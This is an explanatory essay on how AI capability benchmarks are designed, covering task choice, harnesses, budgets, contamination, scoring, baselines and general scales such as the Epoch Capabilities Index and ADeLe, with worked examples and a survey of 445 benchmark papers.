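# Design choices that AI capability benchmarks must settle one by one: tasks, budget, contamination, scoring and baselines

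## What a capability benchmark has to decide

A capability benchmark is a standard test of what an AI system can do. It consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the system, and a rule for turning its answers into a score. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments use them as evidence about risk. The people who build a benchmark have to make five choices: which tasks to include, how much computing and help the system may use, what to do about answers it may already have seen, how to combine the results, and what to compare the total with. Researchers disagree about whether a general method can settle these choices or whether builders have to make them again for each benchmark, based on its purpose.

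### From a question to a score

Each question or assignment in a benchmark is called an item. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science test, has 198 items in physics, chemistry and biology, each with four possible answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, describes how the test is run. The evaluator puts the question and the four answers into a template with instructions on how to reply, then chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. A small program searches the reply for a letter from A to D and checks it against the key. The metric is the rule that turns outputs into a number, in this case the share of correct answers.

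The four software libraries that Epoch AI compared all use different prompt templates, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance alone produces a spread of that size.

For longer tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, a model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. Testing an "agent" therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness can greatly affect the score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, came with a deliberately plain harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded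 the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For the later GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the plain harness and 99.9% with one that uses the developer's own memory features, both on the same set of games held back from the public.

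Besides the harness, a benchmark has to set the budget, which is what a system may use on each item: money, time, attempts, tools and tokens (the units of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that a model reads and writes). Computing resources are also part of the budget and are easy to overlook. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical jobs for coding agents, under six different limits on computing resources, from strict enforcement to no cap. With the same model, harness and items, the success rate rose as the limits loosened.

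Suppose an evaluator has settled all of this and reports 66%. That score describes performance on particular items on a particular day. A capability is what a system can do across a task class, meaning the full set of tasks that the claim is about, and the items are only a sample from it. A statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, introduced in its *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

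Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that inferring a capability from a score always requires a theory of what being capable means. Using a plain average assumes that every item is equally informative and every mistake is random noise around a true score, though few people who report averages state this theory. Other theories, borrowed from the testing of people, let items differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Under these theories, two models with the same percentage correct can get different ability estimates because they failed different items.

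### A formal definition of capability

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, give the idea an exact form. Their starting point is a task, which for them is something wider than one item. It is a pair

t = (Q, φ),

where Q is a probability distribution over items and φ is a judging rule. To test a system f on the task, the evaluator draws an item I from Q, lets the system produce an output O, and applies the rule to get a response L = φ(I, O). The response may be a pass or fail, a grade or a category, and the evaluator sees nothing else. Over repeated draws, the system and the task together fix a distribution of responses, P(f, t).

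Let T be a family of tasks, which we call the task class of the claim. A capability with respect to T is any function C_T(f) that depends only on the distributions P(f, t) for the tasks t in T.

For addition, an item is a pair of whole numbers (a, b) with a request for their sum, and the judging rule returns 1 if the output differs from a + b and 0 otherwise. Each pair is a separate task, so T is infinite. "This system can add" could then refer to the whole profile of error rates, one for each pair, or to the worst error rate in the family. A system that always gets one pair wrong and every other pair right has the worst possible value on the second reading, however low its average error rate. The definition allows both readings. It also leaves open how much a finite test can establish about T, which Wu and colleagues address in the theorems that follow it.

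This notation has no symbol for a budget. Wu and colleagues hold f fixed throughout the test, so the budget is part of f, and a model given an hour counts as a different system from the same model given a minute. This is consistent, but it makes the budget easy to forget. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) instead defines the score on each item as performance under a given resource budget, such as a number of calls or an amount of computing time. Adding a budget to the notation in the same way gives C_T(f, b), the capability of f over T at budget b.

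Also missing is a baseline, the reference performance against which people read a score. A score of 0.66 is hard to interpret without a C_T(r, b′) to compare it with, where r is, for example, a group of people or an older model, and b′ is the budget that r had. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues the parts of an evaluation in words, puts the inference budget among the background conditions of a test and the baselines next to the metric.

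### Two models and a hundred items

A hypothetical test shows how much these choices affect the results. It has 60 short items and 40 long ones. Two models, M and N, have taken it, as have a group of experts and a group of lay people.

| | Short items solved (of 60) | Long items solved (of 40) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 54 (90%) | 8 (20%) | 62 |
| Model N | 42 (70%) | 24 (60%) | 66 |
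| Experts | 57 (95%) | 20 (50%) | 77 |
| Lay people | 36 (60%) | 4 (10%) | 40 |

N leads M by 66 to 62 on these hundred items, but whether it would lead on a larger class of items is uncertain. If the items were a random sample, each score would have a standard error of nearly 5 points (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of items), which is more than the gap. Even if all the percentages were exact, the order of M and N would still depend on decisions that have nothing to do with either model.

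The benchmark's designer chose a mix of 60 short items and 40 long ones. If 80% of the work the test is meant to represent is short, the results should be weighted 80 to 20, and M wins by 76 to 68. In general, when short items make up a share w of the total, M scores 20 + 70w and N scores 60 + 10w. The scores are equal at w = 2/3, so a designer who makes more than two-thirds of the test short puts M ahead, perhaps without noticing.

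Tightening the budget can also change the order, even with the original mix of items. Suppose N solves long items by working on them at length, while M either finds the answer early or not at all. A token cap that cuts N's success on the long items from 60% to 30% but doesn't affect M lowers N's total to 54, while M's stays at 62. Neither model has changed, and a reader who sees only the two totals can't tell that the cap decided the order.

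Contamination is a system's access, in training or during the test, to the items, their answers or close variants. Suppose that 20 of the long items had leaked onto the web before N's training, and that N solved 18 of them and M solved 4. On the 20 long items that did not leak, N solved 6 and M solved 4. M's equal scores suggest that the leaked items were no easier than the other long items, so N's higher score on them looks like the result of memorization. Without the leaked items, M leads on the remaining 80 by 72.5% to 60%.

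However, removing the 20 long items also leaves a test that is three-quarters short items, which favours M regardless of the leak. Restoring the 60/40 weights, with N's clean rate of 30% on long items, gives 62 to 54. M is still ahead, but more than a third of its 12.5-point lead came from the altered mix and not from the leak. The organisers of the ARC contests try to avoid such repairs. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they report top scores only on items they have held back.

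The totals so far are aggregate scores, meaning single numbers that combine several metrics or benchmarks. Each total here combines a success rate on short items with one on long items. Adding up solved items is one way to combine them. Someone worried about a model's weakest spot could instead take the lower of its two rates, and then N wins by 60% to 20%. Someone paying for the runs could also count the price. If M costs $1 an item and N costs $5, M's run costs $100, or $1.61 per solved item, and N's costs $500, or $7.58 per solved item. N's four extra solutions cost $400 in all, which is absurd for routine office work but might be cheap for a search for dangerous flaws in a power grid's software.

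The human scores in the table don't affect the order of M and N, but they do affect how a writer would describe the two models. Both score below the experts' 77 and well above the lay people's 40, so a writer could describe them as short of professional standard or as well above what an ordinary person can do. The headline "experts still ahead" would also leave out the long items, where N solves 60% and the experts 50%.

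### What "no general solution" could mean

M and N trade places because somebody made a choice differently. A general method would be a rule for making that choice, and this arithmetic doesn't show that such a rule is impossible. People who say that no such rule exists can mean quite different things, and those claims need different evidence.

People who say that a benchmark cannot establish a capability may mean that this has been proved impossible. Wu and colleagues prove that for rule-like capabilities, such as getting every sum right, no test with a feasible number of questions can in general rule out many errors among the untested items. The proof assumes that nothing is known that links the tested items to the untested ones, and its conclusion holds only under that assumption. It also doesn't help decide which baseline to use or what budget is fair.

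A weaker claim, and the usual position in official guidance, is that the right choice depends on the purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to settle first why they are testing, since the purpose shapes every later decision. It suggests average accuracy for typical use and worst-case figures for judging risk. NIST likewise holds that there is no single formula for AI performance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* adds that automated benchmarks cannot serve every objective. ARC Prize now publishes both of its harness results because it regards one as showing how models compare under identical conditions and the other as showing how well a model does with the harness its developer built for it.

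Even when the right design depends on a benchmark's purpose, a rule can take that purpose as an input. A firm whose work is 80% short jobs has a correct weighting for the test above, and it can find that weighting by counting its jobs. People still dispute how many design choices such a rule could settle, and in particular whether two careful designers with the same purpose would end up with the same benchmark. NIST says that consistent practices in the field "are only beginning to emerge", which suggests that at present the two designers often would not.

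A benchmark's design may separate people from machines only for a time. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize expected that the number of moves a player needs would continue to distinguish the two. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as its baseline. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than that on nearly every level when it used its developer's memory features. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, again only with those features. Such a benchmark is close to saturation, where scores are too near the top to tell strong systems apart.

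*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same process at the level of individual items. Questions that are far too easy for the best systems stop distinguishing between them, so the useful part of a test shifts to harder questions as the systems improve. In the invented test, once the successors of M and N both solved 59 of the 60 short items, the choice between a 60/40 and an 80/20 weighting would no longer affect which one wins, because the model that does better on the long items would lead at any weighting that counts them.

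## The case for one general scale

M and N changed places because every design choice applied to a single test of a hundred items. Some researchers think evaluators should stop relying on single tests. They note that in published results, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, even when the subjects have little in common. If the scores mostly reflect one underlying ability, evaluators can estimate it from dozens of benchmarks at once, and the quirks of each will matter less. Other researchers would rate every item on fixed scales of difficulty, or trust only the order in which tests rank the models. All of them hope to replace at least some of the choices that builders now make test by test.

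### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for its general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI now computes the index from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*.

The index is meant to make models comparable even though most benchmarks can only distinguish models over a narrow range of ability, and developers rarely test their models on the same ones. For example, the early language model GPT-2 was much better than its predecessor, GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If models A and B have both taken one benchmark, and B and C have both taken another, B's results let us compare A with C and see which benchmark is harder.

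To turn such overlaps into numbers, Epoch AI borrows item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m gets an ability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. Epoch AI's *Methodology* joins them in an S-shaped curve:

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, an early set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

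| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of the range, ARC-AGI separates models more than twice as sharply, but it covers a much narrower band of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this trade-off. Items of similar difficulty make a benchmark sensitive only within a narrow band, while items of widely varying difficulty cover a wider band but leave fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

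An evaluator can also run the formula backwards, from a score p to an ability:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

If a new model scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, both results imply an ability of about 150. If it instead scores 48% on ARC-AGI, that result implies 145, while the WeirdML result still implies 150. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best-fitting ability is about 145.6, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI scores change more with ability in this range. A model at 145.6 should score about 50% on WeirdML, so the other nine points count as error, even if the model really is good at machine-learning problems.

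Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the fit estimates them along with the abilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Epoch AI's current version produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends of the curve give little information about ability.

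The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Among non-reasoning models the rate was 6 points a year. The index is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, but each has a 90% interval that runs from about 159 to between 164 and 165.

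Growth rates like these assume that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that in theory it does, so going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. A different S-shaped curve could keep the models in the same order while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. In reply, Epoch AI can point to the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The same objection applies to this comparison, since both measures depend on tests that people wrote with current models in mind, and a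 shared flaw could make both appear to speed up together.

### How much one number captures

If the formula were exactly right, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, because a higher ability always means a higher expected score. M and N break this rule because M is better on short items and N is better on long ones. Whichever model gets the higher ability, the formula will be wrong about one kind of item. A single scale is useful only if real models seldom differ in this way.

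Ho and colleagues find that the formula fits fairly well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the fit because they come from the same scores used to fit the formula. As a harder test, Ho and colleagues used the ability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, which were not used to fit the formula. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA-Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Pooling many benchmarks therefore predicted an outside measurement better than a typical single benchmark did, which is probably the best argument for the index.

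Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on.

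The first sum captured about half the variation, with positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks, as one would expect of a general ability. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave high weight to agentic tasks and low weight to vision and the hardest mathematics, and it got its name because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Many of the scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models before running the analysis, so the exact size of this second factor is unreliable.

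Even a small second factor affects how to interpret the first. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made the Claude models of that time exceptional at advanced mathematics. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed the cause of the correlation as unknown. The cause matters most when predicting how models will perform on new kinds of work. A high ECI would be a good reason to expect success at such work in a deep world, but a much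 weaker reason in a contingent world unless developers had already worked on something similar.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) offers a more mundane explanation for a dominant factor. Psychologists' factor models use only test scores, which is reasonable for people. But language models also have a known size, the number of adjustable values in the network, and size strongly predicts their scores. Kearns fitted several statistical models to a large set of public results and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for size. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some measurement error. In this model, the dominant factor disappeared. The model also predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than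 an approach based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance.

Kearns's finding bears on construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A factor that mostly tracks size can still predict scores, but calling it "reasoning" or "intelligence" would be a mistake. But size is unlikely to explain all of the ECI. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed the same, better algorithms alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year on their original scale, with a wide range of 0.1 to 0.5. The total rise for the best models is 0.55 units a year.

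People are harder to place on a single scale than Claude is. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore replaces the single ability with four, which it labels fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question-answering. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the single index did.

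The extra axes required extra assumptions, though. Scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and at first repeated runs produced different axes. To fix this, the lab required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and favored estimates that put each new release in a model family above the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, enough to move some forecasts by years. An analyst who finds one axis too crude can use four, but the results will depend partly on the analyst's own assumptions.

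More recently, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a skill that the index might miss altogether. In *R³-Bench*, they gave models contests of six problems (three easy, two medium and one hard) under one shared budget, counted in tokens or in actions with tools. There were 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used when it had no limit. They also ran every problem alone at several budgets to find out how often the model solved it at each, and used these results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. If the best division would have yielded four correct answers and the model got three, its "gap ratio" was 25%.

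ECI did not predict these gaps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are about one point apart on the index, but in the abstract reasoning contests with tools and the tighter budget, GPT-5.5 fell 63% short of its best division and Opus 4.8 only 3%. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models across all their conditions. On average, the two models' gap ratios differed by 10 to 21 percentage points in pairs within 3 ECI points of each other, and by 12 to 19 percentage points in pairs more than 4 ECI points apart.

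This is weaker evidence against the index than it may seem. The gap ratio compares each model with its own success on single problems, which removes much of what the ECI measures, and ten pairs is a very small sample. But dividing effort between jobs is a real skill, and adding more benchmarks that give every item its own budget gives an index no information about it.

### Rating what each item demands

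The ECI describes a whole benchmark with one difficulty and one slope, so it cannot predict which items a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates what each item requires and then measures how much of each requirement a model can meet. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call the method "comprehensive, scalable and standardising" in a passage quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

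Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how much material it contains, which also affect its difficulty. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples at every level. A classic psychology question asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how easily someone could guess the answer.

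Rating items by hand would take far too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scales and compared its ratings with human ratings. In the preprint, GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on each of the 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Fifteen language models then attempted the items.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues find this level by plotting the success rate at each level of demand and fitting a falling curve. Almost all items make demands on more than one scale, so at level 3 of a scale, for example, they count only items whose other demands are no higher than 3. The 18 abilities form a profile that can explain individual failures. In the preprint's simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system is predicted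 to fail because the item's demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability is only 2.

To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues use a more flexible method than this comparison. For each language model, they train a separate statistical predictor that takes an item's ratings and outputs the probability that the model will succeed. The usual measure of such a predictor is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a benchmark average, because it gives every item the same probability.

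On new items from familiar tasks, the AUROC was 0.84, averaged over the fifteen models with more weight on the stronger ones. It fell to 0.81 when Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks out of the training and to 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were off by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones. It also needed 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the predictor based on ratings needed 4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

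The drop to 0.75 came mainly from reasoning models, the kind that matters most now. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their items miss too many of the possible combinations of demands, and that too few items are hard enough to make strong models fail. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, already solved 84% of the items. The scales have no upper limit, but they can't distinguish between the models of late 2026 until someone writes items for the higher levels.

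Zhou and colleagues present their method as an alternative to factor analysis, a family of techniques that look for a few hidden abilities, or factors, behind many scores. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, they object that the factors depend on which models are in the data and that researchers have to decide afterwards what the factors mean. They cite two earlier studies of language models, one that found three factors and another that found a single factor. The ECI has a similar weakness, since Epoch AI says that a model's value can shift when other models' results are added, even if its own results have not changed. An ADeLe profile depends only on the model's own answers and the item ratings.

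This is an advantage, but people also chose the 18 scales. They come from a classification of abilities based on human psychology, animal research and AI, and according to the supplement, all such classifications are "culture-laden". The predictions do not show that these scales are the right ones, because eleven broader scales predicted success about as well, and so did a selection of only six. ADeLe's accuracy is good evidence that rating demands works, but much weaker evidence that the mind of a model or a person divides into these 18 parts.

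### Rankings in place of scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt would stop treating absolute scores as a benchmark's main product. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test questions secret, but machine-learning researchers published them and competed on them for years. This should have ruined the results, yet the field made rapid progress.

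Hardt's explanation is that the models kept the same order even though their scores changed. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too, though their accuracy there could be quite different. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection drawn from messy web data and made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

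This fits well with the ECI's formula. A model with an ability of 150 is expected to score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so its percentage on one is a poor guide to its percentage on the other. But any model with a higher ability should beat it on both. If a single ability explained the scores, rankings would be stable across benchmarks, and Claudiness is an example where they are not.

Hardt accepts that the old stability does not carry over to today's language models. They were trained on different and mostly unknown data, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes training every model on the same task before testing it. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking have another problem, related to Arrow's theorem about voting. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. On some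 popular benchmarks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

Rankings would also answer only some of the questions people ask. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two designs. But a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether the best model can carry one out, and some model will rank first even if none can. ADeLe goes further than Hardt here, since it predicts absolute success rates on unfamiliar benchmarks. Its average error of 4 points suggests that absolute scores can carry over to new benchmarks when someone has measured what the items demand.

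### What the methods leave to the designer

All of these methods still require someone to choose the tasks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and that selection determines what "general" ability means. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even if the questions stayed the same. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which would be unnecessary if one number served every purpose. ADeLe at least shows which abilities the chosen tasks require. For example, it showed that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

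A general scale helps least with the choice of budget. Many of the ECI's scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and Epoch AI combines a model's best score on each benchmark into one value. An ADeLe profile likewise describes a model with whatever budget it had during the test. With either method, someone would have to run N again to find out how it would have done under a tighter token cap, and that cap could also reverse a ranking.

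General scales partly address contamination. A leaked benchmark distorts the result less when it is one of 41 than on its own. Epoch AI also adds its own test runs to developers' reports, which may be selective, but it concedes that developers can still raise their models' scores by optimising for benchmarks. ADeLe rates how unusual each item is, which helps to identify questions that a model might have memorised. However, an item's rating is the same for every model, including one that trained on the answer.

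The ECI's biggest change is to how results are combined. The fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the data, so nobody has to decide by hand how many points FrontierMath is worth compared with an easier test. But these weights reflect how much a benchmark reveals about general ability, and a user may care about something else. The firm whose work was 80% short jobs was right to prefer M, and a higher ECI for N would not have changed that. With ADeLe, the firm could rate a sample of its own jobs, predict each model's chance of success on them and average the results, without needing a general number.

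The ECI also supplies a baseline for comparing models, since it places every model on the same scale as GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparisons with people are harder, as the four-axis version shows. ADeLe's levels have meaning without a comparison group. An ability of 4 in logical reasoning, for example, means about even odds of success on items that demand level 4. But to find out whether a model with that ability is better than the person now doing the job, someone would have to test the person too.

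## The case for deciding benchmark by benchmark

The firm with mostly short jobs only wanted to know which model would do its own work best. People who favour deciding benchmark by benchmark think everyone who relies on a score has a particular purpose, as the firm did. In their view, a measurement is good or bad only for a purpose, so the decision that the score will inform should determine the tasks, the budget and the baseline.

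Sometimes, for example, an easy test is the right one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe an imaginary multiple-choice test about solving problems in laboratory experiments, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluator fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Helping with real laboratory work is probably much harder than picking an answer from a list, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. The same test would be useless for ranking strong models if they all scored near the top.

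The 2014 edition of the professional standards for educational testing, quoted in *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Strictly speaking, then, a test can only be called valid for a particular use. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that real people had asked, has since served as part of a test of general language understanding and as part of a measure of social bias. Evidence that it works for the first purpose does not show that it works for the second.

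### What construct validity requires

A construct is something a test is supposed to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of evidence for construct validity, most of them from psychology. For example, a set of mathematics problems meant to measure reasoning has content validity if it covers all the important parts of reasoning, and predictive validity if high scorers also reason well elsewhere. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other reasoning tests, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with scores on tests of something else.

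Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because their scores on most benchmarks are correlated. Models that score well on a reasoning test usually score well on a test of factual knowledge too, so the reasoning test may be measuring something broader than reasoning.

### From a purpose to a benchmark

Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD) turns these ideas into a procedure. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a 2003 framework for school tests. Before anything else, designers write down which systems they will test, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them. They then work through five "modules":

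1. **Capability:** define what the benchmark should measure and connect it to the intended use.
2. **Content:** build a pool of items that draw out evidence of that capability.
3. **Adaptation:** decide how to instruct or prepare the systems, without putting some of them at a disadvantage.
4. **Assembly:** choose which items from the pool to use, and check that they provide enough evidence.
5. **Evidence:** decide how to score each response and how to combine the scores.

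In each module, designers have to describe their choice, justify it and support it. The justification is only a hypothesis, such as "a model that prefers these sentences holds stereotypes", and the support is evidence that the hypothesis is true. Blodgett and others had earlier checked several stereotype benchmarks and found that some items stated facts, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim, so a model's preference for those sentences is not evidence of prejudice.

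Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on three existing benchmarks. The most ambitious was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which combined 15 datasets when it appeared in 2022. The researchers found a problem before reaching the first module. HELM's builders let users decide how to use and interpret the results, and without a stated use, nobody can check whether the benchmark measures the right things.

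HELM aims to measure "practical utility", which it divides into seven parts, including accuracy, calibration and fairness. Liu and colleagues welcome the explicit division but object to some of the definitions. For example, HELM defines accuracy as an umbrella term for the usual accuracy metrics. If those metrics define accuracy, no evidence could show that they measure it badly.

In the content module, Liu and colleagues found no argument for why BoolQ's questions, which HELM's builders reused to measure social bias among other things, would reveal that bias. HELM did better on the adaptation module because every model sees the same five worked examples before each question from a dataset, whereas the builders of the other two benchmarks prescribed no method. For assembly, HELM's builders use at most 1,000 items from each dataset but don't explain how they select them.

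One of HELM's bias metrics counts words associated with different groups in a model's output, such as "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people, and compares the counts with an equal split. In their analysis of the evidence module, Liu and colleagues ask why these are the right groups and why an equal split is the right standard. A model that accurately summarised news from Mexico would write many Hispanic surnames, which this metric would count as imbalance. It's also unclear what the metric could measure in BoolQ, where the expected answer is yes or no.

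Liu and colleagues drew these findings from the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, without examining the websites or code, which may contain some of the missing reasons. They also leave open whether ECBD leads to better benchmarks when designers use it from the start, and they warn that it could be expensive or become a box-ticking exercise. ECBD sets the order of the questions but not the answers, so two designers with the same purpose could both complete its 20-question worksheet conscientiously and still build different tests.

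### How 445 benchmarks were built

If choices should follow from a purpose, benchmark builders need to say what they are measuring and why their items measure it. Bean and colleagues checked how often builders do this, starting with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out articles that didn't fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

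The experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its metrics and the claims its builders made.

| What the articles reported | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Items chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Items chosen partly for that reason | a further 27.0% |
| Some random sampling of items | 17.1% |
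| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |

The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because almost half of the definitions covered concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The figure for construct validity may be too high, because it includes articles that only suggested that their design better reflected what users want.

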